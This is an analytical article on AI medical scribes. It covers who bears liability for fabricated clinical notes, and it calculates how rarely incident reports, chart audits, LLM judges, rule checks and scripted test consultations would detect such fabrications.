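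Experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive recommended deadlines for review, so that clinicians check notes while they still remember the visit. The advice makes sense because physicians at Davis often assessed their drafts hours after the visit. The experts also suggested prompting clinicians to confirm medicines, doses and allergies, and continuing audits after a pilot ends. A hospital should adopt only the rules it intends to enforce. If its policy requires review within two hours and most doctors take a day, a patient's lawyer could use the policy to show that the hospital knew what safe practice was but did not enforce it.

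### Whether a signature should carry the responsibility

All this advice assumes that clinicians who review a draft will usually find its errors, but the planted-error experiment on AI-drafted replies gives good reason to doubt that. Doctors can fairly object that the law holds them to a standard most of them cannot meet.

Courts generally judge a doctor against competent colleagues, so a doctor who missed a fabrication could argue that most colleagues would have missed it too. If the court agreed, and also accepted the vendor's argument that signing the note made the doctor responsible for it, the patient might recover nothing from either the doctor or the vendor.

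That defence should not always succeed. Most drivers break the speed limit sometimes, but this does not excuse a crash. The defence would also be weak in the breast cancer case, because a doctor who had just asked the patient to come back for an examination should have noticed that the note already gave the result. It is much more persuasive if the invented line was "no family history of breast cancer" and the doctor read it at the end of the day, after 20 visits with similar questions.

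There are still good reasons to hold the signer responsible. The clinician is often the only person who can tell whether an examination took place, and a clinician who could blame the software for any error would have less reason to read the note. But holding only the signer responsible puts the pressure on the person with the least control over the conditions in which notes are written. The hospital sets the number of appointments, and the vendor designs the template and can see complaints from all its customers.

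A better rule would place more of the liability on whoever could most easily have prevented the error. If a note misstates a dose the doctor chose an hour earlier, that is probably the doctor. If a template fills in examinations nobody performed, it is the vendor, which can correct the fault once for every customer. A hospital that knows its doctors are signing hundreds of unread notes should be held responsible for allowing it. The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare also favoured shared responsibility in its September 2026 recommendations.

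Sharing responsibility could make lawsuits slower and more expensive, because three parties would argue over their shares while the patient waited to be paid. The health system could avoid this by compensating the patient first and then recovering the vendor's share. England already has part of this arrangement, because state schemes cover most negligence claims against NHS hospitals and GPs. But to recover money from the vendor, the health service would have to refuse a hold-harmless clause when it bought the scribe.

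## Calculating whether surveillance would find a rare fabrication

A hospital can't correct a false note, or recover money from the vendor, until somebody discovers the error. Nobody appears to have tracked fabrications from the draft to an incident report, so the share that hospitals discover is unknown. A rough calculation can still show what a safety team should expect.

Suppose a hospital group records 50,000 visits a year with an AI scribe, about as many as UCSF's physicians recorded in 16 months. Every rate in the table is an assumption.

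| Step | Assumption | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe puts a serious fabrication in the draft | 1 in 500 visits | 100 |
| The clinician signs the note without removing it | Clinicians catch 60% | 40 |
| Somebody later notices that the note is wrong | 10% | 4 |
| Somebody traces the error to the scribe | 25% | 1 |
| Somebody files an incident report about it | 10% | 0.1 |

On these assumptions, 40 serious fabrications enter the record each year, and the safety team receives one report every ten years on average. Each of the 100 fabrications in drafts that year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a report, so the chance of at least one report in a given year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

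A year without reports is therefore almost no evidence that the notes are accurate. Even if the scribe fabricated something serious in 1 in 50 drafts, ten times the assumed rate, the hospital would have a 37% chance of receiving no reports. Taylor found very few reports blaming AI in Pennsylvania, and Dai and colleagues found comments on under 1% of encounters at UCSF. For the same reason, both findings fit a wide range of error rates.

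### Which step matters most

The first two assumptions are probably too favorable. Physicians at Davis rated nine hallucinations in 356 drafts 4 or 5 for harm, about one for every 40 drafts. In the planted-error experiment, the average physician caught only a third of the flawed replies.

Estimates of how many errors and harmful events are reported vary widely. *Introduction to Trigger Tools for Identifying Adverse Events*, from the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, states that only 10% to 20% of errors are ever reported. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reports captured about 4% of the harmful events that reviewers found by searching patients' records. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), reports that hospitals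 had recorded about half of the harm to hospitalised Medicare patients, in an incident system or by some other means. In 2012, HHS OIG had found that they recorded only 14%.

These figures mostly concern harm that a reviewer could recognise from the record, and none concerns fabrications. Such harm is easier to find than a false sentence that looks normal. The shares of fabrications that people notice and trace to the scribe are guesses.

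| Change to the assumptions | In signed notes | Noticed | Traced | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 40 drafts has a serious fabrication | 500 | 50 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Clinicians catch a third | 67 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Clinicians catch 90% | 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| People later notice half | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Investigators trace every error that anyone notices | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
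| Staff report half of the traced errors | 40 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half at each of the last three steps | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Noticing the error is the step that limits surveillance most. Even if staff reported every error that anyone noticed and investigators traced them all, 36 of the 40 would stay hidden. An AI checkbox on the incident form, like MedStar's, can help only with the other four.

For patients, the clinician's review matters more than anything that happens later. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would keep another 20 fabrications out of the record each year, five times as many as people would notice later under the original assumptions. It would also halve the number of reports, so a hospital with careful clinicians could have as few reports as one where staff rarely file them.

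The calculation treats all fabrications as equally easy to spot, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of the 100 are conspicuous and half are plausible, and clinicians catch 90% of the conspicuous ones and 30% of the plausible ones. The overall catch rate is still 60%, but 35 of the 40 fabrications left in signed notes are plausible. Later readers will also find the conspicuous ones more easily, so the few reports that arrive will make conspicuous fabrications seem more common in the record than they are.

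### How many notes an auditor would have to read

A hospital could compare a random sample of drafts with the recordings instead of depending on reports. Suppose auditors check 300 drafts and find no serious fabrication. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the audit can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. That rate would produce almost 500 serious fabrications in 50,000 visits. At the assumed rate of 1 in 500, an audit of this size would find none 55% of the time.

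To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fabrication that occurs at a rate *p*, auditors need to read *n* notes, where

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995 notes, which would take 250 hours to check at five minutes each. Five minutes is optimistic. At the speed of the clinicians in Bedi's experiment, a full check of a simulated visit would take more than seven minutes, and the audit would take 364 hours.

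Even if the hospital found one fabrication, it could estimate the rate only very roughly. One case in 2,995 notes is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 540. The hospital would know that the scribe can make the error, but not whether it happens once every few years or almost twice a week.

Detecting a change takes many more notes. Suppose a software update doubles the rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (the test's power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of notes needed before and after the update is

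n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To detect a rise in the fabrication rate from 0.001 to 0.002, auditors would need about 23,500 notes from before the update and another 23,500 from after it. Reading them would take one person about two years, working full-time. The hospital would also have to audit every visit for nearly six months on each side of the update, and the vendor might well release another update in that time. With 1,000 notes on each side, auditors could reliably detect only an increase of roughly tenfold or more.

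Small audits are much better at tracking common errors. The omission rate in the census of commercial scribes was 15.4%, and auditors could detect a doubling of that rate by reviewing about 114 notes from before the increase and 114 from after. A quarterly audit of a few hundred notes is therefore worth doing, but a hospital shouldn't treat a good result as evidence about rare fabrications.

These calculations assume that auditors recognise every fabrication and that errors occur independently. If auditors miss some, or if errors cluster in certain templates or clinics, the hospital will need to review more notes.

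### Why ordinary chart review would miss it

Many hospitals already use a trigger tool to search patients' records for harm. The tool is a list of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as a blood transfusion or an abnormal laboratory result. A reviewer, usually a nurse, checks each record for these clues, typically spending no more than 20 minutes on it. A doctor then reads the flagged records and decides whether the patient was harmed.

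The most common version is IHI's Global Trigger Tool, which has 53 triggers. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2025) found that it flagged an average of 86.6% of harmed patients and correctly left 68.2% of unharmed patients unflagged. Only about one in seven of the studies that used the tool reported such figures, and the review excluded outpatient care, where much of the research on scribes has taken place.

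The usual samples are also small. IHI recommends a random selection of inpatient records and warns that the tool is not meant to find every harmful event. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes the typical routine as reviewing ten records every two weeks, or 260 a year. In the hypothetical hospital, 1 in 1,250 signed notes contains a serious fabrication. If each record held one scribe note, a year's sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one serious fabrication.

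More fundamentally, reviewers take the record as true. *Occurrence of No-Harm Incidents and Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients*, which used a trigger tool on 150 admissions for strokes and related attacks, acknowledges that such reviews cannot detect events that nobody recorded. *Establishing a trigger tool based on global trigger tools*, which studied obstetric patients in China, reports the same weakness for medication errors that staff rarely document. A fabrication is even harder to detect, because the record contains positive evidence that nothing is wrong.

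Chart review could detect the injuries in both the hypothetical ramipril case and the breast cancer case and still miss what caused them. In the ramipril case, a trigger tool could well pick up the patient's fall. The reviewer would then find a dose of 10 mg in both the note and the prescription, and would probably class the fall as a side effect of a correctly prescribed drug. In the breast cancer case, the reviewer would find a late diagnosis and a normal examination recorded ten months earlier.

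New triggers might work better for scribes. A hospital could search for allergies or diagnoses that first appeared in a scribe's note and that another clinician later deleted, or for diagnoses with no test, prescription or earlier mention to support them. Either pattern could have an innocent explanation, so the reviewer would need to know what was said in the visit, which usually requires the recording.

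### How long recordings survive

Most published retention periods are short. UCLA Health keeps the audio and transcript for 14 days, and Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days for its Dragon Copilot scribe, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Oman Observer. UCSF Health tells patients that it permanently deletes recordings within 30 days and uses them only to write notes.

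Some vendors let customers choose how long to keep recordings or transcripts. Heidi's *Healthcare data storage and retention* lets an organisation keep transcripts for between 1 and 90 days. Jane's clinic software, according to its guide *AI Scribe*, can keep recordings indefinitely, delete them after a set number of days, or delete them as soon as it has produced a draft. The last setting removes the audio before the clinician can check the draft against it. Commure's *Data Retention Policy*, by contrast, keeps audio, transcripts and drafts for six years, even if the clinician deletes them from the account.

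Keeping transcripts for six years is unusual in the United States, if a December 2025 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Goodman and Morgan is right. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of the article, reports that most American institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. The claim is based on conversations with colleagues and in national networks, because institutions rarely publish their policies.

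Hospitals delete recordings largely because they fear malpractice suits. The insurer ProAssurance warns in *Always On* that a complete recording would "undoubtedly be discoverable", and that even a small inconsistency with the note could make the whole record look unreliable. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes the same legal risk. A lawyer could use such inconsistencies to argue that the doctor had not checked the draft properly, but a safety team needs to find them to improve the scribe.

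NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript after a clinician approves the summary, unless they need them for longer to monitor safety and accuracy. However, its suggested wording for patients includes a promise that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate". A hospital that wants to audit recordings would have to change that wording first. Patients can also request any audio or transcript that the organisation still holds, and the organisation must pause deletion when they do.

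A hospital could run a good audit without keeping every recording. To audit 2,995 of 50,000 visits, it would select about 58 a week, or 6%, and delete the other recordings on the usual schedule. The software should select visits at random after the clinician has signed the note, so that clinicians don't know which notes to check more carefully. Under UCLA's 14-day limit, auditors would have to finish each batch within two weeks or keep those recordings longer.

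Removing names from the files would reduce the privacy and legal risks, and IPCSG's summary lists permanent removal of identities among the article's proposals. But if an auditor then found an invented aspirin allergy, nobody could tell whose record to correct, so it would be better to remove the identities after the audit. According to the same summary, US law may protect transcripts from discovery when an institution uses them strictly for quality improvement. In *All about AI scribes*, the law firm McDermott advises institutions to weigh uses such as quality control against liability. A hospital should get legal advice before assuming that its audit is protected.

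### Comparing better methods

The next table applies several methods to a year of notes from the hypothetical hospital, 40 of which still contain a serious fabrication after signing. A person takes five minutes to read each note. The table assumes that a tenth of visits, such as those by telephone or with several speakers, produce half of the fabrications. It also assumes that a tenth of the fabrications describe something impossible, and that an LLM judge detects fabrications as well as the best one detected planted errors.

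| Method | Reviewers' time | Signed fabrications found, out of 40 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Little | 0.1 | Somebody must first notice the error |
| Random audit of 2,995 notes | 250 hours | 2.4 | Misses most individual cases |
| Random audit of 299 high-risk notes | 25 hours | 1.2 | The hospital must know which visits are risky |
| LLM judge on every note, with people checking its flags | 115 hours | 37 | May do much worse on real errors |
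| Automatic rules on every note | Depends on false alarms | 4 | Finds only impossible statements |

The random audit would find about 24 times as many fabrications as incident reports would. If auditors compared the recording with both the draft and the signed note, they would also see which errors the clinician had caught. They would find only about six serious fabrications in the drafts each year, so it would take several years, or several hospitals, to estimate reliably how often clinicians catch them. Spread over all 50,000 visits, the audit takes 18 seconds per visit. That is nearly half of the 39 seconds that the scribe saved per visit in the earlier estimate, although the auditors need not be the doctors whose time the scribe saves.

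Concentrating on risky visits finds more fabrications per hour of review. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes random audits weighted by clinical risk, with a short period of access to the audio before it is deleted. The audits are mainly meant to check clinicians' reasoning, but the sampling method would work equally well for scribes. Once the audio is deleted, auditors would rely on transcripts, which is risky when looking for fabrications because the speech recogniser may have invented the text. The paper also proposes keeping audit findings separate from discipline. This is sensible, because doctors who expected punishment for each missed error might stop using the scribe in difficult visits, leaving only the easy ones to audit.

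A small practice can't run an audit of this size. Interviewed in *Are AI scribes safe?* (Shryock, 2025), Topaz advises practices to keep comparing a diverse sample of notes with what people said in the visits. A practice that checked ten notes a month would have about a 21% chance each year of seeing a fabrication that occurs in 1 in 500 drafts. It would still find common problems, such as missing details or poor performance with certain accents.

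The LLM judge looks far better than any other method in the table, but its estimate of 37 is the least certain. Judges raised many more false alarms on real notes than on planted omissions, and the same might happen with fabrications. If the judge flagged 20% of notes instead of 2.7%, people would have to spend more than 800 hours checking about 10,000 notes. The hospital should also have people check a random sample of unflagged notes against the audio, because otherwise it won't know what the judge misses.

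### Rules for impossible statements

Software could detect some fabrications without a recording by comparing the note with the appointment system. For example, it could flag any note that describes listening to the chest when the appointment was a telephone visit. This check would have caught the telephone examinations that Fox and colleagues found. Because it could run on every note before the clinician signs, it would find such errors even if they were extremely rare.

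The rule needs some care because patients can report their own temperature or blood pressure by phone, and a clinician may mention an earlier examination. A doctor can see a rash on video but can't feel an abdomen. The software should therefore look for findings that require touch or a stethoscope and, rather than delete them, ask the clinician to confirm them.

Other rules could check the patient's age and sex against the record or reject impossible measurements. In one consultation in the census, a scribe took a temperature the patient had measured at home and recorded it as an observed vital sign of 13.7°C. A range check would have caught the number, but not the false claim that the clinic had measured it. No such rule would catch a fabricated "no masses found" after an in-person visit, because an examination could have taken place.

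### Repeating test consultations

Scripted consultations avoid the problems of privacy and deletion because the hospital owns the recording and knows exactly what it contains. They also need far fewer notes than an audit of real visits to detect a change. Suppose the scribe invents an examination in 10% of runs of a script, and an update raises this to 20%. By the same formula, detecting the increase would take about 200 runs before the update and 200 after, compared with 23,500 ordinary notes on each side.

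One run per script is not enough. According to Healthcare Dive, a scribe's output varies between runs because the software predicts likely words. If an error occurs in 10% of runs, one run has a 10% chance of showing it, ten runs have a 65% chance, and 29 runs have a 95% chance. Playing a seven-minute recording 200 times would take about 23 hours, or less if several devices listened at once.

It is hard to choose scripts that provoke errors. In the 30 consultations where Fox and colleagues had planted traps, only 18.3% of the notes had a verified error, compared with 43.4% for the British recordings. A hospital should try out many scripts and keep those on which its scribe fails. It should also write new ones regularly and keep them secret, since a vendor could otherwise tune its product to pass. Even then, errors might double on the test scripts without doubling in the clinic.

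The hospital also has to know when to run the tests. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three products in the census, so they could only record the dates of their notes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend retesting healthcare AI after a version change, and restricting it or returning to the old version if performance falls. To do this with a scribe, the hospital would need a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates and keep the previous version available. Without one, the hospital would have to repeat the tests every month or so and look for changes.

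### Pooling results from many hospitals

Under the original assumptions, one report reaches a safety team for every 500,000 visits. A national body would need 1.5 million visits to expect three reports of serious fabrications, and more if hospitals failed to pass them on, as they often do. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only five of the 15 recorded harmful events that federal or state rules required them to report.

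Reports are also too rare to measure most changes, even if the national body knows how many visits they came from. To detect a doubling in the rate of reports with 80% power, it would need about 24 reports before an update and 47 after. At an initial rate of one report per 500,000 visits, that means almost 12 million visits before the update and almost 12 million after, each more than Canada's national programme had recorded by June 2026. A single detailed report can still be very useful, because other hospitals with the same product can search their own notes for the same error.

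Pooling audits would be much more efficient. If ten hospitals each checked 300 notes from the same version of a scribe, together they would have 3,000, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fabrication that occurs in 1 in 1,000 notes. Each hospital would need only 25 hours of reviewers' time. They would first have to agree on one review standard, because different standards alone could make their results differ severalfold.
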